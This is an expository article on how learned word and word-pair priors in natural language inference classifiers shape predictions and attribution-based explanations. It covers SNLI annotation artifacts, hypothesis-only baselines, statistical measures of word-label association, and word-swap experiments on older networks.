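# Learned priors in text classifiers and the misleading explanations they can produce

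## Natural language inference, word evidence and learned priors

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed list of labels, such as spam or not spam, complaint or praise, supported or not supported by some other text. Its makers train it on many thousands of texts that people have already labelled, instead of writing the rules by hand. Training adjusts the program's internal numbers until its labels mostly agree with the human ones. The classifier learns patterns peculiar to its training data along with facts about the language. If nine out of ten training texts containing a certain word were labelled "complaint", that word will push the classifier towards "complaint" in a new text, even one written by a satisfied customer. This push is a *learned prior*, the weight that a classifier gives to a word, a pair of words or a whole class because of its frequency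 with a label in training, regardless of what else the text contains.

Learned priors cause problems for explanations as well as for accuracy. A common way to explain a classifier's decision is to highlight the words that contributed most to it. Sensible highlighted words don't show that the classifier used the meaning of the text, because this method can highlight the same words when the classifier only followed a pattern in its training data. Much of the research on this problem concerns natural language inference, a task that depends on how the words of two sentences relate and for which there is a large dataset of the words people would highlight.

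### The task and its data

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence (the *hypothesis*) follows from another (the *premise*), contradicts it, or does neither. *Reading Why* (Tongloy, Pongsopa and Jomtarak, 2026) illustrates the task with the premise "A woman working long hours". The hypothesis "A woman is working" follows from the premise, so its label is *entailment*. "A woman is sleeping" cannot be true at the same time as the premise, so its label is *contradiction*. "A woman is working in a factory" may or may not be true, so its label is *neutral*.

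These sentences come from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, or SNLI, which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. It holds 570,152 sentence pairs, about a hundred times as many as comparable earlier collections. The premises are captions that people had written for photographs in an earlier project. About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote the hypotheses. Each worker saw a caption, but not the photograph, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photograph, one that might be true, and one definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors" (true), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (possibly true) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (false).

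Each caption required one hypothesis of each kind, so the three labels are almost equally common. The hypotheses are short, averaging 8.3 words and punctuation marks against 14.1 for the premises, so a single word can provide much of the evidence for the label. The premise and hypothesis describe the same scene. Bowman and colleagues illustrate why this is necessary with two reports of a sinking boat, one in the Pacific and the other in the Atlantic, which contradict each other only if both are about the same event. Similarly, sleeping and running contradict each other only if they describe the same person at the same time.

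The labels are matters of judgement. For about a tenth of the pairs, four other workers each chose a label without knowing the author's. At least three of the five labels agreed for 98% of these pairs, and all five agreed for 58%.

Three years later, *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added explanations to the labels. Annotators received a premise, a hypothesis and the correct label, highlighted the words they considered essential for that label, and then wrote a sentence of explanation using those words. Each training pair has one explanation, and each validation or test pair has three. Annotators had to highlight at least one word in the premise for an entailment and at least one in each sentence for a contradiction. For a neutral pair, they could highlight words only in the hypothesis. They were also asked to focus on the non-obvious elements rather than on parts of the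 premise that the hypothesis repeats. According to a count by Tongloy and colleagues, the annotators highlighted about one word in three.

Researchers often judge a classifier's highlights against these human ones, which were made without any classifier and record why a person who had already been told the answer thinks it is right. Some of the pattern in the human highlights also comes from the annotation rules. Annotators were not allowed to mark the premise of a neutral pair, so a classifier that properly compared both sentences would have to disagree with them.

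### From a prediction to highlighted words

An NLI classifier computes three scores, one for each label, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. For scores $z_1, z_2, z_3$, the probability of label $c$ is $e^{z_c}/(e^{z_1}+e^{z_2}+e^{z_3})$. The classifier predicts the label with the highest probability. *Generating Token-Level Explanations for Natural Language Inference* (Thorne et al., 2019) describes a typical system of the period, in which one network encodes each sentence, another mechanism aligns the words of the two sentences, and a last stage computes the three probabilities. Users can't tell from this output which words affected the prediction.

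An *attribution score* is meant to supply that. It is a number for each word of the input, standing for the word's contribution to the prediction, and the words with high scores are the ones to highlight. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define such scores relative to a *reference input*, an empty or neutral input with which to compare the real one. Their reasoning is that people who assign blame to a cause have in mind what would have happened without it. For text they suggest an input of zeros. (A network represents each word as a list of numbers, its embedding, and so "no word" can be a list of zeros.)

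Four ways of computing the scores will recur.

*Deletion* scores a word by removing it, running the classifier again and measuring how much the predicted label's probability falls. It needs no access to the classifier's internals. However, a sentence with a missing word may be unlike anything in the training data, so the probability may fall because the sentence is odd rather than because the word is gone.

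*Gradient-based scores* use the slope of the output, which is how fast the probability would change if the numbers in a word's embedding changed slightly. A common version multiplies this slope by the numbers themselves ("gradient times input"). But the slope at one point can be misleading. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the score is zero too, even though the change in $x$ alone raised the output from 0 to 1.

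*Integrated gradients*, the method that the same authors propose, repairs this by adding up the slopes along the straight line from the reference input $x'$ to the real input $x$. For a classifier output $F$, the score of the $i$-th number is

$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

The scores then add up exactly to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness.

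*Shapley values* come from the economics of sharing costs. The method starts from the reference input, inserts the words one at a time, and records how much the output changes with each word. A word's Shapley value is the average of its changes over all possible orders. Since $n$ words have $n!$ orders, in practice the method can use only a sample of them.

Reasonable attribution methods can disagree, even on a problem small enough to check by hand. Suppose the output is the smaller of two numbers, the reference is 0 and 0, and the input is 1 and 3. The output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients attributes the whole rise to the first number, which sets the minimum, while Shapley values attribute half to each number. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer seems "somewhat subjective". Methods also disagree on real sentences. Tongloy and colleagues used several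 methods to rank the words of 1,000 e-SNLI test pairs for one type of small neural network, then removed the top word. The network's answer changed in 14% of pairs when gradient times input had chosen the word, 31% when integrated gradients had, and 55% when deletion had. Removing a random word changed the answer in 5 to 6% of pairs. The test favors deletion because it repeats that method's own procedure. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. Each method depends on a choice of what the absence of a word means and what to compare the input with, and a set of highlights has a definite meaning only once those choices are known.

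In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two qualities that earlier work had often conflated: an explanation is *faithful* if it reports what the model actually used, and *plausible* if it convinces people. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the program's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because nothing in it would make the judge suspicious. Jacovi and Goldberg also hold that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who knew the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. If they are right, an explanation's agreement with the e-SNLI highlights is evidence only that it is plausible.

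They add that presenting an explanation as a score for each word assumes that the words contribute independently. That assumption is doubtful in NLI, because the label depends on a relation between two sentences. Thorne and colleagues likewise suggest that explanations for this task should compare words in pairs.

### Three kinds of prior, and local evidence

One kind of learned prior, the *class prior*, is a classifier's tendency to favour a label before it has taken any word into account. It reflects how common the label was in training. SNLI's three labels are nearly equally common, so the class prior gives none of them much of an advantage.

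A *word prior* attaches to one word. Camburu and colleagues give "sleeping" as an example of a word that occurs mostly in contradiction hypotheses. A classifier with a strong prior on that word could label the hypothesis "A woman is sleeping" a contradiction regardless of the premise.

A *word-pair prior* attaches to a pair of words, one in the premise and one in the hypothesis. Bowman and colleagues built a classifier whose word-pair priors anyone can read directly. Its features include one for each pair of premise and hypothesis words with the same part of speech, and it learns a separate weight for each pair. They found that a version trained on only 100 examples already gave high weight to "playing" in the premise and "outside" in the hypothesis as a sign of entailment. Playing does not imply being outside, but the two usually go together in photograph captions because most of the scenes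 are outdoors. A neural network can learn the same associations, but it has no such list of features, so nobody can simply look up their weights.

*Local evidence* is the evidence for or against a label that comes from reading the present text in context. In the premise "A man who was sleeping is now jogging", the words "was" and "now" place the sleeping in the past, so a reader who understands them will not think that the man is asleep. Unlike local evidence, a learned prior has the same effect on the classifier whatever the surrounding words are. Using local evidence also depends on things the classifier learned from data, such as that jogging is a kind of running.

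### Weighing priors against evidence

A formula from probability theory makes it possible to put these quantities on one scale. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, use it to explain classifiers. It works with odds, the probability that a label is right divided by the probability that it is wrong, and takes their natural logarithm, so that even odds become 0, favourable odds positive and unfavourable odds negative. For a label $h$, its complement $\bar h$ (all the other labels together) and pieces of evidence $e_1, \dots, e_n$,

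$$\ln\frac{P(h \mid e_1,\dots,e_n)}{P(\bar h \mid e_1,\dots,e_n)} = \ln\frac{P(h)}{P(\bar h)} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln\frac{P(e_i \mid e_1,\dots,e_{i-1}, h)}{P(e_i \mid e_1,\dots,e_{i-1}, \bar h)} .$$

The log odds of a label equal its log prior odds plus the sum of the evidence terms. Each term, called a *weight of evidence*, compares how likely that evidence is if the label is correct with how likely it is if the label is wrong. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues give the example of a doctor who knows that a fever doubles a patient's odds of having the flu. The fever then has a weight of $\ln 2$, whether flu is rare or common that month.

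The equation is exact, but its individual terms depend on the order of the pieces. Each term measures what a piece adds once the earlier pieces are known, so a different order may change the terms, though not their total. Order stops mattering if one assumes that the pieces are independent given the label (the "naive Bayes" assumption), but words in a sentence seldom are. The equation also compares one label with all the others together, so a case with three labels needs a further comparison to separate the remaining two. Finally, it requires the probability of the text given the label, while an ordinary NLI network computes only the probability of the label given the text. For such a network, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues have to estimate the terms with a second model, fitted to the first one's predictions. A neural classifier therefore need not contain anything that corresponds to the individual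 terms.

The word "prior" also has two meanings here. In the formula, only the class prior is called a "prior", and everything that comes from the words counts as evidence. A word-pair prior in the sense used here therefore enters the sum as an evidence term, though whether it should is part of the dispute.

The following example and its numbers are invented. The premise is "A man who was sleeping is now jogging" and the hypothesis is "A man is running", so the correct label is entailment. If the three labels are equally common, the class contributes $\ln(1/2) = -0.693$ to the log odds of contradiction against the other two labels. Suppose that 200 training examples had "sleeping" in the premise and "running" in the hypothesis, and that 180 of them were contradictions. The odds of contradiction given this pair are then 180 to 20, or 9 to 1, and their logarithm is 2.197. Subtracting the class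 term gives the pair's own contribution, $2.197 - (-0.693) = 2.890$. Suppose also that "now jogging", given the pair, contributes $-1.5$.

| | Contribution | Running total | Probability of contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class | −0.693 | −0.693 | 0.33 |
| Pair (sleeping, running) | +2.890 | 2.197 | 0.90 |
| "now jogging" | −1.500 | 0.697 | 0.67 |

The words "now jogging" lower the probability of contradiction from 0.90 to 0.67, but the classifier still predicts contradiction, which is the wrong label. With the plain premise "A man is sleeping", the sum would stop at the second row, and the classifier would correctly predict contradiction with probability 0.90. The pair contributes 2.890 in both cases.

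An example like the jogging one, whose correct label differs from the label that the prior favours, is a *conflict case*. A prior *overrides* the local evidence when the prediction follows the prior in a conflict case and would change if the prior were removed. The prior does so in the jogging example, because removing the pair's 2.890 and keeping the other terms brings the total to $-2.193$ and the probability of contradiction down to 0.10. The second half of the definition is needed because a classifier can get a conflict case wrong for other reasons. If it had mistaken jogging for something incompatible with running, so that "now jogging" contributed $+1.5$, the total without the pair would be 0.807 and the classifier would still predict contradiction, with a probability of 0.69. Establishing an override in a trained network takes experiments, because the network has no separate term for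 the prior that one could remove, as one can in this sum.

Suppose an attribution method highlights "sleeping" and "running" in the jogging example, and a reader concludes that the classifier found the man asleep in one sentence and running in the other. The model may be at fault, with the highlights accurately showing that it gave a learned association more weight than the sentence it was given. The explanation method may be at fault instead, because the pair of words mattered, and separate scores for each word cannot show that, however the 2.890 is divided. The reader may have mistaken a statement about influence for a statement about meaning. Or nothing may be at fault. The pair pointed to the right label in 180 of 200 training examples, and a classifier that relies on such a reliable sign will sometimes be wrong, as will anyone who reasons from what is usually true. We cannot tell from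 the scores alone which of these is the case. Sundararajan and colleagues found that none of the empirical tests they could think of distinguished a misbehaving model from a misbehaving attribution method, so they turned to axioms.

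## Which words and word pairs predict the label in the training data

The jogging example used a hypothetical pair of words that appears with the contradiction label nine times out of ten. SNLI contains equally strong patterns, many of which come from how people wrote its hypotheses. Workers had to write an entailed, a neutral and a contradictory hypothesis for each caption, so they had good reason to find a quick formula for each kind and reuse it.

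### How the writing task shaped the hypotheses

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, infer these recipes from the words the workers used. Several of them appear in the SNLI hypotheses written for the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock". The entailment hypothesis mentions "at least three people" on the dock, which drops the sexes and makes the number approximate. The neutral hypothesis adds a motive, that the woman is selling the sticks to provide for her family. The contradiction uses "not" to deny that she is taking money for any of the sticks.

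Across the corpus, entailment hypotheses tend to use general words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", which cover a premise's dog, guitar or beach. Neutral hypotheses add details that the premise leaves open, so they contain disproportionately many modifiers ("tall", "sad"), superlatives ("first", "favorite") and reasons introduced by "because". Words that signal a contradiction include "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing", as well as "sleeping", which rules out almost any activity in a photograph, and "cat", probably because so many of the photographs show dogs. No single word is very frequent, which suggests that the workers used many different strategies.

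Some of these patterns may come from the workers' instructions. Their example about two dogs contained "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose ("to catch a stick"), and Gururangan and colleagues think it primed the workers to write similar sentences.

Hypothesis length also helps predict the label. The median neutral hypothesis has 9 words and punctuation marks, while 60% of entailments have 7 or fewer. Workers apparently wrote many entailments by deleting words from the premise, since 8.8% of entailment hypotheses contain only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

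Longer phrases can predict the label even better than single words. *HypoNLI* (2020) searches the training data for patterns with gaps and finds that hypotheses of the form "A [word] [word] outdoors" are entailments 95.9% of the time. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) lists "a human", "an animal" and "is outside" among the two-word phrases that signal entailment. It also attributes one kind of neutral hypothesis to invented intentions. For example, a man doing tricks on a dirt bike becomes a man practicing for a competition.

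### Guessing the label without the premise

A *hypothesis-only model* measures how much all these habits together reveal about the label. Researchers train a classifier on the hypotheses and their labels, without the premises, and compare its accuracy with that of always choosing the most common label. If the hypotheses alone carried no information about the labels, the two accuracies would be about the same. Gururangan and colleagues ran this test with fastText, a simple classifier that uses only words and two-word sequences. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran it independently with a neural network that processes the words in order. Both groups also tested MultiNLI, a successor to SNLI that used the same writing task but took its premises from fiction, letters, telephone conversations and other sources. MultiNLI has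 a "matched" evaluation set from the same kinds of text as its training data, and a "mismatched" one from other kinds.

| Dataset | Test by | Hypothesis only | Commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Gururangan and colleagues | 67.0% | 34.3% |
| SNLI | Poliak and colleagues | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI, matched | Gururangan and colleagues | 53.9% | 35.4% |
| MultiNLI, matched | Poliak and colleagues | 55.5% | 35.5% |
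| MultiNLI, mismatched | Gururangan and colleagues | 52.3% | 35.2% |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | Poliak and colleagues | 55.2% | 35.2% |

A classifier that labeled half the hypotheses correctly and guessed the rest at random would score about 67%, since random guesses are right a third of the time. An accuracy of 67% therefore does not mean that two thirds of the hypotheses reveal their labels.

Stronger classifiers are not much better at predicting the label from the hypothesis alone. In *Dissecting vocabulary biases datasets through statistical testing and automated data augmentation*, Nguyen (2023) got 69.4% on SNLI with a small version of ELECTRA, a network already trained on a large body of text. Tongloy and colleagues got 64.8% with logistic regression on just a list of the words. Most of what the hypothesis reveals about the label therefore seems to lie in the choice of words.

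One of the ten datasets that Poliak and colleagues tested, MPE, is close to a control for the effect of writing hypotheses to fit a label. Its hypotheses, like SNLI's, derive from photograph captions, but people labelled them only after they were written. The hypothesis-only model scored 42.4% on MPE, exactly the share of the most common label. Single words were also less predictive in MPE. In SNLI, 88% of the hypotheses with "sleeping" and all of those with "Nobody" were contradictions, whereas in MPE the figure was only 51% for "sitting", the most frequent word on the dataset's list for contradiction. The comparison is imperfect because MPE has only about 10,000 examples, which gives a classifier much less to learn from.

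Hypotheses generated by a program can also contain such clues. In the SPR dataset, a program made the hypotheses by filling in templates. The hypothesis-only model reached 86.6% accuracy on it, compared with 65.4% for always guessing the most common label and 80.6% for the best published system that also used the premises. Many of these hypotheses resemble "Experts were sentient", which is true of experts in practically any premise, so the model could get them right from general knowledge. In another dataset, FN+, a program replaced words in the premise with supposed paraphrases, and bad replacements made the sentences ungrammatical. Poliak and colleagues found that only 20% of 50 hypotheses the model had correctly labelled "not entailed" were grammatical, compared with 88% of 50 it had correctly labelled "entailed". A high hypothesis-only score is evidence that the hypotheses carry information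 about the label, but that information can come from workers' writing habits, facts about the world or grammatical errors introduced by a program.

### Measuring the pull of one word

To find out which words are responsible, one needs a measure of association between a word and a label. Gururangan and colleagues use *pointwise mutual information* (PMI),

$$\text{PMI}(\text{word}, \text{class}) = \log\frac{p(\text{word}, \text{class})}{p(\text{word})\,p(\text{class})} .$$

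Pointwise mutual information is the logarithm of how often a word and a label occur together, divided by how often they would if they were unrelated. A word unrelated to the label gets 0. With natural logarithms, a word that occurs with a label 1.8 times as often as expected gets $\ln 1.8 = 0.59$, whether it occurred twenty times or twenty thousand.

PMI can be misleading for rare words, because a word that appears only once, in a contradiction, has the highest PMI with contradiction that any word can have. Gururangan and colleagues therefore smooth the raw counts by adding 100 before computing PMI, as if every word had occurred 100 more times with each label. This hardly changes the PMI of common words but moves that of rare words towards zero.

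Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a statistical test instead. Suppose a word occurs $n$ times and a share $\hat p$ of these occurrences have a given label. If the word carried no information, the expected share would be $p_0$, which is 1/3 for SNLI's three labels. Their statistic is

$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}} .$$

The denominator is the typical size of the chance variation in a share based on $n$ occurrences, so $z$ measures how far the observed share is from one third, in multiples of that size.

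Three invented words illustrate how far the choice of measure matters.

| Word | Contradictions / uses | Share | PMI | PMI with 100 added | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 12 / 20 | 0.60 | **0.59** | 0.05 | 2.53 |
| Common | 400 / 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.18 | **0.14** | 4.47 |
| Very common | 36,000 / 100,000 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.08 | **17.89** |

Each measure puts a different word first, and plain PMI and $z$ rank the three words in opposite orders. Gardner and colleagues criticise PMI because, with equally common labels, it ranks words by their share alone. This is true of plain PMI, but smoothing already moves the common word above the rare one. Smoothing does not raise very common words that lean only slightly toward one label, and SNLI has many of these. "For" and "to" have the highest $z$ for neutral, and "there" has the highest for entailment, though none of them looks like a giveaway.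 Nguyen's counts, from a different test, also show a common word with a slight lean, since hypotheses with "people" as their subject are entailments 41.9% of the time.

Testing many words at once requires a stricter standard, because some will deviate by chance. Gardner and colleagues divide a significance level of 0.01 by the 28,000 words in SNLI's vocabulary, which gives a threshold of about $z = 4.96$. The common word in the table falls just below it. With the same share and 1,250 uses, the word would exceed the threshold, although its association with the label would be no stronger. So $z$ is best taken as a measure of how certain an association is, and PMI of how strong it is. Both matter for a learned prior, because a classifier needs enough examples to learn the association and a split uneven enough for the association to improve its predictions.

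Collecting more data from the same workers does not help. Gardner and colleagues model a biased writer as someone who draws examples from an unbiased supply and, whenever a certain word comes with the "wrong" one of two labels, throws the example back with probability $r$. The word's share with the favoured label is then $1/(2-r)$, or two thirds if the writer rejects half of the unwelcome examples. The number of examples does not appear in this formula. A larger dataset has the same lean and merely makes it easier to detect, and indeed a random 24% of SNLI has far fewer words above the line than the whole. (Gardner and colleagues also hold that every single-word association in a language task is spurious, a much stronger claim and a disputed one.)

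These regularities are also hard to delete afterwards. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing the contradictions that contain "no" leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailment hypotheses, so it then predicts those labels instead.

### Data that crowd workers did not write

Trying to avoid these regularities by pairing existing sentences, instead of asking people to write hypotheses, can introduce a different one. In *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020) used a program to find pairs of similar sentences in news text and Wikipedia, and paid workers only to label them. In the news pairs, premise and hypothesis shared 47% of their distinct words when the label was entailment and 22% when it was contradiction, compared with 24% and 18% in news data where workers had written the hypotheses. Shared vocabulary was a much better guide to the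 label in the automatically paired data, and Vania and colleagues concluded that writing was still the best option available.

Another way to try to avoid these associations is to have language models write examples, since they cost little to use and don't tire. *WANLI* (2022) describes a dataset written by GPT-3 and human workers together. The $z$-statistic still identifies words associated with a label in this dataset. Apart from "not" and "no", these are mostly different from the words associated with a label in MultiNLI, and some, such as "second" and "was", have no evident reason to be associated with any label.

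*Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025) makes the most direct comparison between human-written and machine-written data. Proebsting and Poliak gave three models from 2023, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, the instructions that SNLI's workers had received, and had each write hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises. The labels were mostly sound. Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94% of GPT-4's labels in a sample of 300, compared with 93% of SNLI's own. But hypothesis-only versions of BERT, a widely used pretrained network, reached between 86% and 96% accuracy on the machine-written data and 72% on SNLI. A simple classifier using ten well-chosen words exceeded 60% accuracy on each machine-written set, while on SNLI ten words barely beat always guessing the most common label.

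The models seem to have used the same strategies as the workers, but fewer of them and more often. In GPT-4's hypotheses, "outdoors" and "person" point to entailment, and "friends" and "enjoying" to neutral. "Swimming" occurs in 16,281 of its hypotheses, 92% of which are contradictions, and these make up roughly a third of all the contradictions it wrote. By comparison, "sleeping" occurs 1,747 times in a part of SNLI of the same size. Some words probably come from the example in the instructions. In Mistral's data, 99% of the occurrences of "there", which opens the example's true caption, are in entailments, and 91% of the occurrences of "couch", which is in the false caption, are in contradictions (compared with 81% in SNLI). A classifier trained only on SNLI's human-written hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses and 72% on SNLI's own.

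Proebsting and Poliak used a single prompt and did not filter the output. A model that handles one premise at a time has no record of the phrases it has already used, so it can repeat the same one ten thousand times. Their result is a warning about raw output from these three models, but data from newer models or a more careful procedure could well be better.

*SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset on Southeast Asian culture, reports that two versions of Google's Gemma model scored between 21% and 29% without the premise, below the 33% expected from random guessing, and takes this as evidence that the data are robust against such clues. (The scores are F1, which combines how many of a label's examples a model finds with how often it is right when it gives that label.) This evidence is weak because the models appear to have answered from a prompt, without training on the dataset, so they could not learn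 its peculiarities. A score below chance may also just mean that a model without a premise calls nearly everything neutral. If F1 is averaged over three equally common labels, a model that always gives the same answer scores 17%.

### From single words to pairs

So far the clues have all been in the hypothesis. Premise words in SNLI and MultiNLI can't predict the label by themselves, because each premise comes with one hypothesis for each label. About a third of any premise word's examples have each label, so its PMI with each label is close to zero. A premise word can help predict the label only in combination with something in the hypothesis.

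PMI and $z$ can also be computed for word pairs, with $n$ as the number of examples that have the first word in the premise and the second in the hypothesis. A high value may still be due to the hypothesis word alone. If 88% of examples with "sleeping" in the hypothesis are contradictions, then about 88% of examples with the pair ("dog", "sleeping") will be contradictions even if "dog" has no bearing on the label. To test whether the pair is more informative than "sleeping" alone, $p_0$ should be 0.88 instead of 1/3.

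The greater difficulty is the shortage of examples. Tongloy and colleagues count 549,367 training examples in e-SNLI and 22,319 entries in its vocabulary, which allow 498 million ordered pairs. An average premise of 14 words and hypothesis of 8 form a little over a hundred pairs. Even if no pair occurred twice, the training data would contain only about 62 million pairs, or 12% of those possible. The true figure must be much lower, since pairs like ("a", "is") recur constantly. If one word appears in one of every thousand premises, and an unrelated word appears in one of every thousand hypotheses, only about 0.5 examples in the whole corpus should contain both.

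Small counts make the tests weak. A word that occurs only in contradictions must occur 14 times to pass a 0.01 test corrected for 28,000 words. A pair must occur 23 times if the test is corrected for every possible pair, and most pairs occur far less often. Researchers therefore reduce the number of pairs in advance. Bowman and colleagues kept only pairs whose words share a part of speech, and *Analyzing Compositionality-Sensitivity of NLI Models* (2018) uses only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. This does not remove the problem. Bowman and colleagues' classifier, which also had features for pairs of two-word sequences, labelled 99.7% of its training examples correctly but only 78.2% of the test examples, as one would expect if many of its features were too rare to be reliable.

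But a word pair can strongly predict the label even when neither word does on its own. The invented counts below are for examples with one colour word in each sentence.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | red | 90 | 50 | 10 |
| red | blue | 10 | 50 | 90 |
| blue | red | 10 | 50 | 90 |
| blue | blue | 90 | 50 | 10 |

"Blue" occurs in 300 hypotheses, 100 with each label, so its PMI and $z$ are both zero. The same holds for "red", and for both words in the premise. Of the 150 examples with "red" in the premise and "blue" in the hypothesis, 90 are contradictions, which gives a PMI of 0.59 and a $z$ of 6.93. A hypothesis-only model could do no better than chance on these 600 examples, whereas a model that used the word pairs would get 60% right. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2019) builds a similar artificial dataset, in which one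 string of letters entails another only if their first letters match.

The pattern in the table partly reflects meaning, since a red shirt is not blue. But it fails in ten examples. The premise might, for instance, mention a red shirt and navy trousers while the hypothesis is about blue trousers.

There are fewer measurements of real word pairs by label than of single words. Proebsting and Poliak measured pairs involving words about men and women, counting only pairs that occur at least three times. In SNLI's contradictions, "men" in the premise goes with "ladies" in the hypothesis, and "women" with "men", so workers evidently made some captions false by changing the sex of the people. GPT-4 did this too, and also paired "women" with "suits". These scores measure how strongly two words are associated within the examples of one label, not how well the pair predicts that label. In GPT-4's data,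 for example, "women" and "ladies" are among the most strongly associated pairs under entailment, neutral and contradiction alike.

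## Whether classifiers follow the word pair or the sentence

The presence of a pattern in the training data does not prove that a classifier uses it. A hypothesis-only model has to rely on the wording of the hypothesis because it receives no other input. A network that receives both sentences could rely on the same wording, ignore it, or use it only when the rest of the text leaves the label in doubt. These strategies would give the same answer on most examples, because the most common label for a word pair is usually correct. To find out which strategy a network uses, researchers have to alter the sentences so that the pair and the sentence favour different labels, or so that the pair is new to the network.

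### Swapping two words

In *Behavior Analysis of NLI Models*, Sanchez Carmona, Mitchell and Riedel (2018) tested word-pair priors directly, using three networks trained on SNLI, all now obsolete. The *conditional encoder* processes the premise one word at a time, then the hypothesis in light of the premise. The *decomposable attention model* matches each word in one sentence with similar words in the other, compares the matched words and adds up the results, ignoring word order. *ESIM* also matches words, but first processes each sentence in order, so that a word's representation reflects its neighbours. On SNLI examples kept out of training, the three scored 78.2%, 85.4% and 88.2%.

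The researchers took training examples that had one word of a chosen pair in the premise and the other in the hypothesis, and swapped the two words. Some pairs were antonyms, such as "sunset" and "sunrise". "A soccer game occurring at sunset" contradicts "A basketball game is occurring at sunrise", and it still does after the swap. All the antonym examples were contradictions both before and after the swap.

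The other pairs consisted of a word and its hypernym, a more general word for the same thing. A premise about a girl hugging her brother on a footbridge entails that a pair of siblings are on a bridge. Swapping the two words puts "bridge" in the premise and "footbridge" in the hypothesis, so the label becomes neutral. Sanchez Carmona and colleagues labelled these swapped examples by hand.

They made each swap in two settings. In one, they changed only the two words in the original sentences. In the other, they copied one sentence into both positions, so that only the word pair differed, as in a soccer game at sunset and the same game at sunrise. All of the words and nearly all of the wording had appeared in training, so unfamiliar vocabulary cannot explain the networks' mistakes.

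Sanchez Carmona and colleagues studied three possible influences on the predictions. *Insensitivity* is a tendency to repeat the original example's label after a change that should alter it. *Unseen pairs* occur in the training data in their original order but never in the swapped order. *Polarity* is the label that a pair has most often in training, which its word-pair prior therefore favours.

The table gives the share of antonym examples that each network correctly called contradictions.

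| Antonym examples | ESIM | Decomposable attention | Conditional encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentences, original order | 0.970 | 0.946 | 0.820 |
| Original sentences, swapped | 0.933 | 0.946 | 0.732 |
| Original sentences, swapped, unseen pairs | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| Identical sentences, original order | 0.953 | 0.958 | 0.508 |
| Identical sentences, original order, prior disagrees with label | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.450 |
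| Identical sentences, swapped | 0.933 | 0.929 | 0.480 |
| Identical sentences, swapped, unseen pairs | 0.575 | 0.500 | 0.175 |

Swapping the two words in the original sentences did not change the decomposable attention model's overall accuracy, as if the model had learned that opposites remain opposites in either order. Sorting the 620 swapped examples by the pair's usual label makes its results look different.

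| Usual label of the swapped pair in training | Examples | Called contradiction | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 551 | 543 | 98.5% |
| Neutral | 26 | 21 | 81% |
| Entailment | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| None (unseen pair) | 40 | 20 | 50% |

The model was almost always right about word pairs that had appeared in training mainly in contradictions, but only half the time about pairs that had appeared only in reverse order. It wrongly labeled 12 of the 40 examples with unseen pairs as entailments, but made that mistake in only 3 of the other 580 examples. If it had learned that the two words in a pair are opposites, their order would not have mattered. It seems instead to have learned to associate individual pairs, in a particular order, with contradiction.

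The identical sentences give clearer evidence of a prior. In the original order, ESIM was right about 95% of all the antonym examples but only 40% of those whose pair usually had some other label in training. The decomposable attention model was right about 96% and 50%. The conditional encoder was right only half the time on identical sentences whatever the prior, so its 45% is uninformative. ESIM and the decomposable attention model were both right about 90% of the same pairs in their original sentences. Other words in those sentences also pointed to contradiction, as "soccer" and "basketball" do in the example above. The networks had also trained on exactly those sentences and may have memorised the answers.

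### How many of the errors come from the prior

Sanchez Carmona and colleagues conclude that the networks rely on polarity, but their counts support a narrower claim. They report that, in the original sentences, the decomposable attention model was right about only 64% of swapped antonyms whose polarity differed from the correct label. However, 40 of the 69 examples in that group are the unseen pairs, which have no polarity. Without them, the model was right in 24 of 29 cases, or 83%. Most of the loss in accuracy therefore came from lacking a helpful association rather than following a misleading one, and only following a misleading one can count as the word pair overriding the sentence.

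Applying the same subtraction to the published percentages for the identical sentences gives a different result. The decomposable attention model got about 14 of these 29 pairs right and ESIM about 16, while both models got roughly 98% right when the pair's prior favoured contradiction. So, as one would expect if the models summed evidence terms, a contrary prior did little harm when the rest of the sentence also pointed to the right label, but a great deal when the two opposed words were the only evidence.

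These groups are very small. The accuracies for antonyms in the original order with a contrary prior are all multiples of 0.05 across three networks and two settings, which suggests a group of about 20 examples. A fall from 95% to 40% is too large to attribute to chance even with 20 examples, but that is too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely.

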